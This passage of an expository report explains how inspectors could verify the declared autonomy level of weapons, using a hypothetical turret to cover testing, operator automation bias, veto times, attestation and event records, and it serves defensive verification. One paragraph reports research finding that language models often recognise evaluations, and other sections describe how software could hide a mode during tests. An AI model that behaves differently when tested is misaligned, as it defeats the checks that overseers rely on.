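Pairs of values would have been enough to trigger 70 to 97 percent of the faults, and no fault needed more than six values. But these are only the faults that people noticed and reported, and they are less likely to notice faults triggered by rarer combinations.

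*Test Them All, Is It Worth It?* (Halin, Nuttinck et al., 2019) tested every variant of JHipster, a web-application generator, and so could show what a sample would have missed. It found that 35.7 percent of the variants failed, and traced nearly all of the failures to six interactions between options. A pairwise sample of 41 variants exposed five of the six interactions, and a three-way sample of 126 exposed them all. This is encouraging, but JHipster's faults were easy to see because the application failed to build or run. A turret with a faulty consent check could work normally for months until a link failed at the wrong moment.

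Tests also need to vary the order of events. Five events, such as an approval, a lost link, an expired time limit, a change of mode and the arrival of a second drone, can occur in 120 orders, though some may be impossible in practice. Two tests can cover every pair of events in both orders if the second test reverses the order of the first. Covering every group of three events in all six orders takes at least six tests.

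### Inferring a level from behaviour

An inspector may have no access to the settings, for example when watching another country's weapon from a distance. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) proposes a way to estimate the autonomy level in such cases. Earlier measures require knowledge of the system's goals and design, which an outside observer usually lacks.

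The method compares what a machine does with what a person would do. It starts from a table of recorded human actions, such as a left turn with its speed, duration and angle. Sensors record the machine's actions, and a program lists those that also appear in the human table. If the machine's list and the human list contain the same set of actions, the program treats them as strings of symbols and calculates their *edit distance*, the number of changes needed to turn one string into the other. A greater distance means a more autonomous system. The method produces a score from 0.0 to 5.9, which corresponds to one of five levels modelled on the SAE scale for cars.

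For a gun, the sequence recorded under human control might be "turn, pause, fire, turn, pause, fire". If the gun being tested produces "turn, pause, fire, turn, fire", inserting one pause makes the sequences match, so the distance is 1. The maker could reduce the distance to 0 by programming a second pause, and the gun would then look human-controlled although nobody had approved anything. A human-controlled gun could also look autonomous if it corrects its operator's aim, because it may then move in a way no unaided person could.

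Pittman presents the method as theory, without data or experiments. The paper gives no rule for converting an edit distance, which can grow with the length of the sequence, into a score below 6. A machine also gets no score if its set of actions differs from the human set, although unusual actions may be the best sign of autonomy. Pittman acknowledges that the method depends on good sensors, that biased or deliberately misleading input could distort it, and that each action needs a recorded human equivalent. No later work found by early December 2026 tries the method on a real vehicle or weapon.

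The proposal treats the score as only a *minimum* level, which is sound for any measure of this kind because observation cannot reveal the most a system could do. Observation can therefore prove that a maker has declared too low a level, but not that the declared level is right.

### Software that recognises a test

A weapon could also stay within its declared autonomy level only while it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated emissions tests in a similar way for years. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the cars recognised official tests from the steering position, speed, air pressure and engine running time, and switched the emission controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy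 by measuring exhaust while driving on ordinary roads.

Cars whose software recognized the official emissions test would have passed it every time, so repeating the test would not have helped. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, searched the engine software instead. They examined about 900 versions and found a possible test-recognition function in more than 400, spanning eight years.

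A weapon's software could recognise a test range from its coordinates, the standard sequence of targets or the equipment that feeds it simulated targets. A coded message could also activate a hidden mode. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so if testers tried a different random code in each of 862,560 trials, their chance of finding the right one would be about 1 in 5,000. Combinatorial testing is no better, because it assumes that faults are accidental and triggered by a combination of only a few input values, while someone hiding a mode can make it depend on as many values as they like.

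The Volkswagen case led computer scientists to define such behaviour formally, under the name *software doping*. D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Is Your Software on Dope?*, begin with programs that should treat equivalent products alike, such as a printer that should accept any compatible ink cartridge. The program is *clean* if its output is the same for all of them. For machines like cars they define *robustly clean* behaviour, in which a small departure from a standard test may cause only a small change in the result. In simplified form, let *P(i)* be the program's output for input *i*, let *d* measure the difference between two inputs or two outputs, and let *a* and *b* be agreed limits. Then the program is robustly clean if:

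**for every standard input *i* and every input *j*, if *d(i, j)* ≤ *a*, then *d(P(i), P(j))* ≤ *b*.**

A third definition replaces the fixed limits with a function that sets how much the output may change for each size of departure.

Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns turned these definitions into a test method in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019). They tested a Nissan diesel on altered versions of the official driving cycle, and in one of them its emissions rose by more than the definition allowed.

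Testers could do much the same with the turret by repeating a scripted range run with the drone 100 metres to one side, the turret's clock set a month ahead, or the test equipment out of sight. Permission to fire is a yes-or-no output, so in runs where nobody approves anything, the limit *b* would be zero and the output would have to stay "no" every time.

The definition covers only conditions close to those of the standard tests. A turret that starts selecting its own targets when it is 1,000 kilometres from the range could be robustly clean and still have a hidden mode. Widening the limit *a* covers more such triggers but requires more tests. Ruling out every hidden trigger requires analysis of the program and evidence that the weapon runs that same program.

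Advanced AI models make this problem harder because they may recognise a test without being programmed to. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading language models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though less well than people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes such recognition as increasingly common and warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This would affect a weapon that used such a model to decide when to ask for approval. Inspectors who searched its program for a test-recognition routine might find nothing, because the model's behaviour comes from its training. The turret is not affected, since its consent check is a set of explicit rules.

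### What the Pentagon advises its testers

In September 2025, the Department of Defense issued a guidebook for government teams that test autonomous systems during development. Its advice on human control fits weapons with several modes quite well. Because one system may work with a human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop at different times, testers should examine it with and without human involvement. They should also test the transitions between these arrangements and include cases in which a safety mechanism relies on a person who does not respond.

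The department's advice for each level of human control is less useful for checking a declaration. With a human in the loop, it wants testers to concentrate on the user interface and on whether it lets people make informed decisions. With a human on the loop, testers should assess whether the system notices anomalies and alerts the operator, and whether the operator responds effectively. With nobody in the loop, they should check that the system works reliably within its commander's intent. If a team accepts the maker's declaration that a human is in the loop, it could spend its time on the approval screen and never try to make the weapon fire without approval.

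To cope with the number of possible conditions, the Department of Defense recommends running large batches of simulations first and using the results to choose a few realistic, expensive trials. If the simulations and trials disagree, the simulation probably contains a mistake. The department advises against much testing where earlier results show that the system will easily succeed or certainly fail. This is an efficient way to measure performance, but a maker could hide a mode in the conditions where the weapon seems to succeed easily. Testers checking a declaration should therefore keep some trials for conditions that look uninteresting.

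Several of the other recommendations would help expose a false declaration. The department wants instruments inside the system to record how it reaches decisions. In the turret, these records could show whether the consent check ran before each permission to fire. The department also suggests deliberately causing network failures, slow responses and clashes between simultaneous events, and repeating these tests automatically whenever the code changes. It expects testing to continue after delivery, with "red teams" that try to make the weapon fail, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible.

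It also recommends *runtime assurance*, a separate monitor that can overrule the autonomy software during a test or in service. For the turret, the monitor might block any shot without a recorded approval. This makes tests safer, but it can also hide what the autonomy software would have done. If the army removes the monitor after testing, it will deploy a different weapon from the one that passed. Testers should count every shot the monitor blocks as a failure of the autonomy software, and the declaration should state whether the monitor stays on.

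The guidebook's chapters contain no procedure for checking a declared level. They describe changes between levels as depending on the system's design and the unfolding scenario, and don't treat the level as a setting that a crew, a depot or a licence key can change. They recommend statistical design of experiments but don't mention combinatorial testing by name. The guidebook reproduces the directive's rules on retesting after software changes but doesn't explain how to apply them to a change of settings. A careful team following the advice on transitions would probably test the turret's mode switch, but could more easily overlook the approval time limit.

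## Experiments on human operators' control

Suppose that in every test of "approve each target" mode, the turret's gun fires only after someone presses the approval button. An inspector then knows that the weapon needs an operator's approval. But the operator may not have looked at the picture, may be unable to tell a wrong target from a right one, or may not know which mode the turret is in. These problems depend on the operator, so checking for them takes experiments in which people use the console. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

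### Automation bias and mode confusion

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. An operator might approve a shot at a drone because the software has colored it red, even though its police markings are visible on the screen. The bias can also lead an operator to miss an attacking drone in plain view because the software raised no alarm. The opposite error, rejecting a machine's good advice, is called *algorithm aversion*.

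*Mode confusion* is misjudging which mode is active. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, and investigators thought the crew might have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode where the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute. Similarly, a turret operator who is unsure about a drone may let the request lapse, believing the turret will then not fire, when someone on the previous shift has changed the default to "fire".

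### Following wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had to identify ten aircraft as friendly or enemy, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then usually received a recommendation, which could be right or wrong, and could change their answer. The recommendation came at random from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

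People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Those who knew least about AI switched to match the algorithm about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with some knowledge and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Some people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so these figures are not error rates. In five practice rounds without time pressure, participants got an average of 2.65 right, only slightly more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

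Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where everyone could check the answer against a picture guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the survey respondents in 9.0 percent.

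Those percentages make the bias look smaller than it was, because they include many trials in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that 8.3 percent of cadets and 18.2 percent of the public followed it. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is harder to interpret because the cadet trials probably include rounds in which the cadet and the algorithm agreed from the start, and keeping a correct answer in those rounds would have counted as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues say they kept only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but they count 516 cadet trials, nearly all of the roughly 524 that 236 cadets would have produced with five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions.

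People deferred to the machine far more often when they had nothing to check its advice against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, and the participant could reconsider before deciding whether to fire a missile.

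When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the laboratory reversed their identification 58 percent of the time, and the 423 people online did so 67 percent of the time. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72 percent for first answers to 54 percent for final answers after a disagreement. Online, it fell from 65 to 41 percent. The robot's appearance made little difference, since people still changed their minds 65 percent of the time when a version of it gave its verdict in a text box. Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate real military procedures, and it is reasonable to doubt one's memory of a brief image. For the turret, the results suggest that an approval screen should show the operator evidence as well as the software's verdict.

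When time is short, people can follow a wrong cue even with the target in view. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), whose team included a researcher from Britain's defence laboratory, reports a virtual-reality experiment in which 17 people watched a drone's view of the ground. A marker turned red if the AI judged an object to be a target and blue if not, and participants had 2.5 seconds to give their own answer. They knew that the AI made mistakes. In poor light they were right about 84 percent of the time overall, but only 43.5 percent of the time, below chance, when the marker was the wrong colour.

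Combining the answers of eight participants by majority vote did not help. When the cues were wrong, the majority was right 42.6 percent of the time, because the same marker had misled most of the participants. An army that requires two operators to approve each shot may therefore gain little if both see the software's output first.

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), a companion analysis, compared an assistant that gave its verdict at once with one that gave it after a delay. When the assistant's cue was wrong, participants were right 50.2 percent of the time with the fast assistant and 61.1 percent with the slow one. The delay may have let people form their own view first, but the slow assistant was also more accurate, and participants may have treated it differently for that reason. The analysis is not an independent replication, since its participants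 match those of the earlier experiment in number, average age and sex.

### Supervising weapons that fire unless stopped

The experiments so far concern advice or approval. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, also studied a system that acts by itself unless someone objects. Their 12 participants, chosen for military, pilot or drone experience, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. They tested four versions of the software. In the least automated version, the operator armed and fired every weapon. In the most automated, the software did both, and up to 30 seconds beforehand it displayed a box where the operator could veto the action.

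Operators using the veto version showed signs of automation bias, even though they had 90 to 120 minutes of training and far more time than a gun crew facing small drones. The experiment was small, with two sessions per person and an average of six sessions per version. Cummings and Mitchell also describe two earlier studies of people controlling up to four drones. In those studies, software that asked for consent before acting had clear advantages over manual control, while results for software that acted unless vetoed were mixed.

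### Whether students can stand in for crews

West Point cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for a matched sample of the public, and were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. These results count against Horowitz and Kahn's argument that the public could represent the junior personnel who identify aircraft. They saw no reason to expect the two groups to perform the task differently. Samples from the general public may therefore exaggerate how readily soldiers follow a machine's wrong advice.

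But cadets still differ from turret crews. They took a 12-minute survey, approximately, for a small amount of course credit, and they were not under fire. A crew that has worked with one system for months may be more complacent than a newcomer. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. A reliable turret could therefore make its operator less watchful, and a short experiment would miss this.

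The problem goes beyond military studies. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's reliance on AI, warns that lay users and online workers are a poor guide to a system's actual users. About a third of the studies it covers also simulated the AI. Such experiments are good evidence that an approval step can fail and of what makes failure more likely. They can't give the failure rate for a particular crew and console, so an inspector who wants that rate has to test that crew.

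### How much time a veto allows

In supervised mode the operator's only control is to stop the gun, so it matters how long they have. The longest possible time before the gun must fire is:

**veto time = (detection range − minimum engagement range) ÷ closing speed − processing delay**

The minimum engagement range is the distance inside which the gun can no longer protect the base. The processing delay is the time the software takes to track and identify the target and show it to the operator. Suppose the radar detects a drone at 1,500 metres, approaching at 60 metres per second, and that the minimum range is 300 metres and the processing delay is six seconds. The drone covers the 1,200 metres to the minimum range in 20 seconds, which leaves the operator 14 seconds. If it flew twice as fast, the operator would have only four.

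If ten such drones arrive together, the operator has 1.4 seconds for each. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), by a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a robotics professor, puts the lag between seeing a problem and acting at about half a second, even for someone paying perfect attention. That leaves about 0.9 seconds to examine each drone. The participants in the virtual-reality experiment had 2.5 seconds and did worse than chance when the cue was wrong. Patriot crews in 2003 had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, according to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*.

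The operator often has less time than the formula gives. The gun needs time to aim and fire at each drone, so it can't leave all ten until the last moment. The software may also fire as soon as it has identified a target, which leaves the operator almost none of the 14 seconds, even though the console has a stop button. The minimum wait before firing is therefore an autonomy setting, and the declaration should include it.

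The operator can stop the gun altogether with one button, so a maker might argue that the operator need not judge each drone separately. That works if all ten drones are friendly, but if only one is friendly and the other nine are attacking, stopping the gun exposes the base, and an operator who knows this will hesitate to press the button.

If the operator can't use the stop control in time, "supervised" describes only the weapon's interface. Testers can check this by measuring how quickly trained operators notice a wrong target and stop the shot. Suppose 95 percent do this within five seconds. Checking two drones in turn then takes ten of the 14 seconds available, but checking three takes 15. The maker could fairly call the turret supervised against one or two drones of that speed, but against three or more it is autonomous despite its stop button. More time doesn't help if the screen shows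 only the software's own label for the target, because the operator has no grounds for disagreeing with it.

The article in Technology and Society draws a different conclusion from the shortage of time. It argues that people exercise control best by deciding in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions, and it calls "meaningful human control" ill-defined and possibly a red herring. Deciding in advance may be the better way to run an air defence, but if the decision covers any small drone, the accurate declaration would be "autonomous, within these limits".

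### A trial with planted errors

Military trials with real operators tend to publicise the AI's performance rather than the operators' control over it. In 2025, the US Air Force held a series of experiments in which AI tools suggested courses of action to battle managers. In the second, the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human teams (Henley, 2025, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*). In the third, 97 percent of the best tool's suggestions were viable, and at least one tool made fewer errors than the human planners (Breaking Defense, 2026). An inspector can't learn from these figures whether an operator would have caught one of the bad suggestions.

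Testers can check operators' control directly by planting wrong targets among right ones. They disconnect the gun, feed the console realistic recordings, and have the usual crew work through requests for approval. Most requests are to fire at drones that are attacking, but a few are for targets the crew should reject, such as a friendly drone, a bird or an aircraft outside the permitted zone.

The approval rate by itself reveals nothing about the operator's judgment. Suppose a crew handles 3,000 requests, of which 60 are wrong:

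| What the operator does | Approval rate | Wrong targets rejected | Right targets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every target correctly | 98% | 60 of 60 | 0 of 2,940 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 of 60 | 0 of 2,940 |
| Rejects 2% of requests without looking | 98% | About 1 of 60 | About 59 of 2,940 |
| Rejects 10% of requests without looking | 90% | About 6 of 60 | About 294 of 2,940 |

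The first and third operators have the same approval rate, although one is perfect and the other isn't looking. A low approval rate is no more reassuring, as the fourth operator illustrates. What matters is whether the operator rejects wrong targets more often than right ones:

**discrimination = share of wrong targets rejected − share of right targets rejected**

The first operator scores 1 and the other three score 0. A score near 0 refutes the claim that the crew decides which targets the turret attacks, but the claim that the software waits for approval may still be true. Testers should report both shares as well as the difference, because every right target that the operator rejects is an attacking drone that may get through.

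Decision times add useful evidence. An operator who approves a request 0.3 seconds after it appears can hardly have looked at it. A slow approval is less informative, since the operator may have been studying the picture or talking to a colleague. Testers should look at the spread of times and whether operators take longer over wrong targets, instead of relying on an average.

Several details decide whether the trial is fair:

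- *The errors must be visible.* Experts with unlimited time should be able to spot each one from what the console displays. If they can't, the console gives operators no basis for a decision, and more training won't help.
- *The errors must be rare.* If half the requests are wrong, operators will become more suspicious than they would be in service. But rare errors require a long trial. The arithmetic is the same as for forbidden shots: if crews reject none of 29 planted errors, testers can be 95 percent confident that they would catch fewer than one in ten. At a rate of one error in 50 requests, that takes 1,450 requests, which testers should spread over many operators and different kinds of error.
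- *Another group should judge the same pictures without the software's verdict.* If people reject 90 percent of the wrong targets unaided and 50 percent with the software, its suggestions are probably misleading them. If both groups reject 50 percent, the task itself is too hard.

Researchers can also record each person's decision before and after the software's suggestion, as *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) did for software that warns drone operators about cyberattacks. Comparing the two decisions identifies people who abandon a correct judgment for wrong advice. However, this method makes operators form an opinion before they see the suggestion, which the turret's console does not, so they may look more independent in the experiment than they are in service.

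Operators who know they are in a trial will also be more careful. Airports deal with this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security screeners see during ordinary shifts. An army could do the same in routine training, with the gun disconnected, and collect results over months.

The trial has to cover the declared configurations and workloads, because a crew that catches every planted error at one request a minute may catch none when six arrive at once with an eight-second limit. In the same sessions, testers can check for mode confusion by changing a setting or cutting the link, then pausing the simulation and asking the operator, "What will the gun do if you do nothing for the next ten seconds?" An operator who answers "hold fire" when the gun is about to shoot is not supervising it, regardless of the mode shown on the console.

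## Checking which software and settings are in the fielded weapon

Proofs, tests and crew trials all apply to particular configurations. Suppose the army certifies the turret with build 1 in "approve each target" mode, with no time limit and "hold fire" on a lost link. Six months later the turret is guarding a distant airbase, where crews, mission planners and maintenance staff have all had the chance to change its software or settings. The certificate is useful only if someone can show that the turret still has a certified configuration.

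The US Department of Defense's January 2023 directive gives combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region, a duty that depends on such checks. They must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that requires senior officials' specific approval without that approval. The directive also calls for anti-tamper mechanisms and for technology that the relevant staff can audit, but it does not explain how a commander would find out a particular weapon's settings.

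### Hashes and signatures

The mode shown on the console is weak evidence because the display comes from the software the inspector wants to check. Comparing the whole program with the certified one line by line would be slow.

A *cryptographic hash* is a number that a standard formula computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common formula, produces a number usually written as 64 characters. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and the formula is designed to make it infeasible to construct two files with the same hash. An inspector who has the hash of the certified build can therefore compare 64 characters instead of the whole program.

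A *digital signature* shows who approved a file. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. The turret could be set to install only builds with the army's signature. But builds 1 and 2 would both have valid signatures, as would an old build with a known fault, so the inspector still has to find out which build is installed.

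American military software increasingly comes with evidence of this kind. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, requires machine-readable records of each program's components and build process, including a cryptographically verifiable chain of custody. These records would help an inspector obtain a trustworthy hash for build 1. They cover how software is made and delivered, so they would not show whether a crew had later put the turret in automatic mode.

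### How a weapon reports its configuration

An inspector cannot rely on the turret's software to compute its own hash, because an altered program could output the certified one. *Measured start-up* avoids this by having each program compute the hash of the next program before starting it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives an example in which a program in read-only memory measures the loader, and the loader then measures the core of the operating system. The loader cannot alter the measurement of itself, because the first program has already signed it or put it in tamper-proof storage. In the turret, the chain could continue to the fire-control program and then to the settings.

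Many computers keep the measurements in a protected register that software can add to but not overwrite. If *m* is the register's present value, *x* is the next item and *H* is the hash formula, then:

**new *m* = *H*(old *m*, *H(x)*)**

Changing any item in the chain, or the order of the items, changes the final value.

*Remote attestation* uses these measurements to answer an inspector who may be far away:

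1. *Challenge*: the inspector's computer sends the turret a random number that it has never used before.
2. *Measurement*: a protected part of the turret's computer collects the measurements of the software and settings.
3. *Signature*: the protected part signs the measurements and the random number together, with a secret key that it never releases.
4. *Comparison*: the inspector's computer checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurements with reference values for the certified configurations.

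The random number stops anyone from passing off last month's report as today's.

If the comparison succeeds, the inspector knows that something holding that key signed a report with these measurements after the challenge. To conclude that the turret at the airbase has the certified configuration, the inspector must also trust that the key exists only in that turret, that the measuring programs work, and that the reference values are right. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers who compromise the device's protected part, or the factory process that installs its keys, can forge reports.

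A match does not mean the configuration is safe. If build 2 sometimes gives one drone's track number to another drone, every turret with build 2 will still match its reference value.

The report also covers only the computers that take part. Birkholz and colleagues describe a large network router in which each module measures itself and a main module collects and forwards the results. The turret's report should likewise include the cabin console, since approvals come from there. For power grids and chemical plants, they suggest that dangerous equipment accept commands only from devices that pass attestation. The turret could apply the same rule to approvals. This would block an upstream command program that approves targets without a person, provided that the army leaves that program off the list of acceptable senders.

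### Measuring settings along with code

If the turret measured only its code, all 144 configurations with build 1 would produce the same report, although only 40 of them fit the declaration. The measurement therefore has to include every autonomy setting.

When a weapon has few settings, the inspector can hold a list of acceptable hashes. The list for the turret needs 80 hashes. The version whose time limit can be any whole number of seconds up to 60 has 2,912 acceptable configurations out of 11,616, and their hashes would still fit in a file of about 93 kilobytes.

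A list stops working when a setting can take almost any value, such as a zone boundary that a planner draws on a map. The turret then has to report the settings themselves, under its signature, so that the inspector's computer can apply rules to them. Birkholz and colleagues list four kinds of comparison, and the turret could use all of them:

| Comparison | Example from the turret |
|---|---|
| Equal to a reference value | The program's hash is the one for build 1 |
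| Within a range | The zone extends no more than two kilometres beyond the fence |
| Member of a set | The lost-link setting is "hold fire" or "finish the current engagement and then hold fire" |
| Consistent with other reported values | If the mode is "approve each target", silence does not lead to firing |

Daily mission files need this approach because a certificate can't include the hash of a file that hasn't been written yet. The army can instead certify the rules and the program that applies them. Each morning the planners' computer would check the new file, and an authorised officer would sign it. The turret would accept only signed files and include the hash of the current one in its reports. If the planning office kept a copy of every file, an auditor could later look up the hash and see which targets, zone and hours were in force on a given day. One person's signature could be enough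 for new maps and radio frequencies, while a change to the target list might also need a second person's.

The protected part of the turret's computer should also read the mode afresh each time it answers a challenge. Suppose the turret starts up at 06:00 in "approve each target" mode, the crew switches it to automatic at 09:00, and the inspector sends a challenge at 10:00. If the turret signs the settings it stored at start-up, the report will show the wrong mode despite having a valid signature and the right random number. Birkholz and colleagues note that values may be much older than the signature on them, and that the signer is responsible for making sure they are still current.

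The active program can also change mid-mission. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes a three-hour flight in April 2026 during which Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft switched between two other companies' autonomy programs and then returned to Northrop's own. A start-up measurement could list all three programs without showing which one was in control at a given moment.

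Even an up-to-date report describes only one instant, and a crew could change the mode a minute later. A counter that rises by one with every change of setting, and can never go down, shows how many changes were made between reports. If two reports an hour apart both give the count as 41, nobody changed a setting in between. If the count has risen to 43, there were two changes, and the inspector needs the turret's event records to find out what they were.

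### Flags, interlocks and codes

Attestation reveals a change of settings but does not prevent it. An army that wants to keep the turret out of automatic mode can use several kinds of barrier:

| Barrier | What keeps the crew out of automatic mode | How an inspector can check it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flag | A stored value that marks the mode as unavailable | Attestation, and analysis of every way to change the value | Someone with the right access can change it in seconds |
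| Separately held code | The crew needs a code from a higher headquarters | Analysis of the lock, and the headquarters' list of releases | The code may arrive too late |
| Physical interlock | The trigger has no power until the operator presses a switch | Examining the wiring and testing it with instruments | The gun cannot fire if the switch or cable fails |

The interlock is the easiest to inspect, and it keeps working if the targeting software is faulty. But its design has to match the declaration. If the operator can turn a key at the start of a shift and leave it there, the gun can fire at unapproved targets for the rest of the shift. The operator should have to press the switch again for every target. An interlock suits a gun connected by cable to a nearby cabin. A drone far from its operator has to receive consent by radio, so its consent check depends on software.

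The best-known separately held codes are those for *permissive action links*, locks that prevent an American nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Around 1960, very few American soldiers guarded the American nuclear weapons kept ready with allied forces in Europe, which alarmed visiting members of Congress. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered such locks for NATO forces' weapons in National Security Action Memorandum 160. Most of the details are still secret, but according to public accounts, early versions were mechanical combination locks and later ones are electronic devices deep inside the weapon.

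A code restrains people only if its holders protect it. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman nuclear missiles, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the missiles' unlock code at eight zeros for years to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Whichever account is right, an outsider who knew only that the lock existed could not have known whether it restrained the crews.

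Armed forces may also resist the idea. The BBC reported in 2007 that Britain's air-dropped nuclear bombs had no code locks before they left service in 1998, and that the Royal Navy had objected to such controls because they implied its officers might act without orders.

The precedent only partly fits the turret. A government expects almost never to unlock a nuclear weapon, but an airbase might want automatic mode several times in a week, at very short notice. A drone flying at 30 metres per second would cover 3.6 kilometres if headquarters took two minutes to release a code. A commander who expected an attack would ask for the code in advance, and the turret might then stay unlocked all night. Codes that expired after 30 minutes would limit how long it stayed unlocked. The list of code releases would also show an inspector when the turret could have been in automatic mode, which is more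 than a standing order provides.

### Event records

A record of events can show what the turret did between checks. Each entry should give the time, the active mode, what happened, which track it concerned, and who or what caused it. Here is an invented extract, in which the mode is "approve each target" throughout:

| Entry | Time | Event | Cause | Track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1040 | 13:55:02.1 | Default after eight seconds changed from "drop the target" to "fire" | Operator 7 | None |
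| 1041 | 14:02:07.3 | Approval requested | Software | 17 |
| 1042 | 14:02:11.9 | Target approved | Operator 4 | 17 |
| 1043 | 14:02:12.4 | Fire permitted | Entry 1042 | 17 |
| 1044 | 14:02:13.0 | Approval requested | Software | 18 |
| 1045 | 14:02:21.0 | Fire permitted | Time limit expired | 18 |

A record of the mode alone would make the two shots look alike. The causes show that an operator approved track 17, that nobody approved track 18, and that operator 7 had made the second shot possible seven minutes earlier, perhaps without telling operator 4.

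An auditor's computer can check that every "fire permitted" entry in the record cites an earlier approval of the same track, and that nothing ended that approval before the weapon was permitted to fire. Engineers prove this same property with a model checker, but here the computer checks it against recorded events.

The turret can make the record *tamper-evident* by storing with each entry a hash computed from that entry and the previous entry's hash. Altering or deleting an old entry then makes every later hash wrong. Someone who wants to change the record and holds the only copy could recompute those hashes, so the turret should regularly send its latest hash to a separate office. The office can then detect changes to any entry made before that hash was sent.

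Such a chain cannot ensure that an entry was true when it was written. For example, faulty software could write "operator 4" when nobody pressed the button. It would help if the console signed each approval with a key on the operator's own identity card, and if the turret kept a short video of each engagement. The video would also expose an approval attached to the wrong drone.

### Two United Nations rules for cars

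Car makers already have to provide evidence of this kind. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 kilometres per hour without further input from the driver. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and UN treaty records list 57 parties to it.

Every car with such a system must have a recorder that logs each time the system switches on or off. Each switch-off entry includes the reason, such as the driver using the off control, steering or braking. The recorder also logs requests for the driver to take over, serious failures, and any time the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input. Each entry gives the date, the time and the software present. Investigators must be able to read the data through the car's standard diagnostic port, even after a crash of a specified severity or a loss of main power. According to GlobalAutoRegs,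 a website that follows vehicle regulations, the officials responsible agreed that the recorder's main purpose is to monitor safety and identify when automation was in control, and that settling liability is secondary.

A weapon would need a more precise recorder than the regulation requires. The regulation allows the recorded time to be wrong by up to a second either way, but in the turret's record only half a second separates the approval of track 17 from the permission to fire. If the console and the gun kept separate clocks that imprecise, the shot could appear to come before the approval. Numbered entries that refer to each other avoid this problem.

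The recorder may also overwrite its oldest entries when full. Officials have considered requiring room for 2,500 entries, which they equate with about six months of driving. At five entries per engagement, the turret would fill that space in 500 engagements, so an army would have to collect the data more often or install more memory.

UN Regulation 156, which took effect at the same time, deals with software updates. The maker gives the software behind each approved system an identification number, and must change it when an update is significant enough to require a new or extended approval. The maker must keep a register of the software versions that each number covers, with data for checking their integrity. Before an update, it must assess whether the new software will add or enable any function that was absent or switched off when the authorities approved the car. The maker of a weapon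 with a dormant automatic mode could reasonably have the same duty.

An identification number is weaker evidence than attestation because the maker assigns it, whereas attestation measures the program afresh. The two regulations also leave out settings, which is a more important gap for weapons. One requires a software identification number and the other a record of when the automation was on, but the turret's time-limit setting could change from "drop the target" to "fire" without affecting either. Rules for weapons would have to require a record of settings as well.

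### Weapons out of reach, lost weapons and owners who hold the keys

A drone may be unable to answer a challenge when it is being jammed, and it may have to keep its radio silent when it is hiding. An army can check it before launch instead. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the checking computer gives a device a signed result that the device can present later. A launcher could refuse to release any drone whose result was more than 12 hours old. After launch, the army would have to rely on a proof that nothing can change the settings in flight, or on records that it recovers afterwards. A drone that explodes on its target destroys any record it has not already transmitted.

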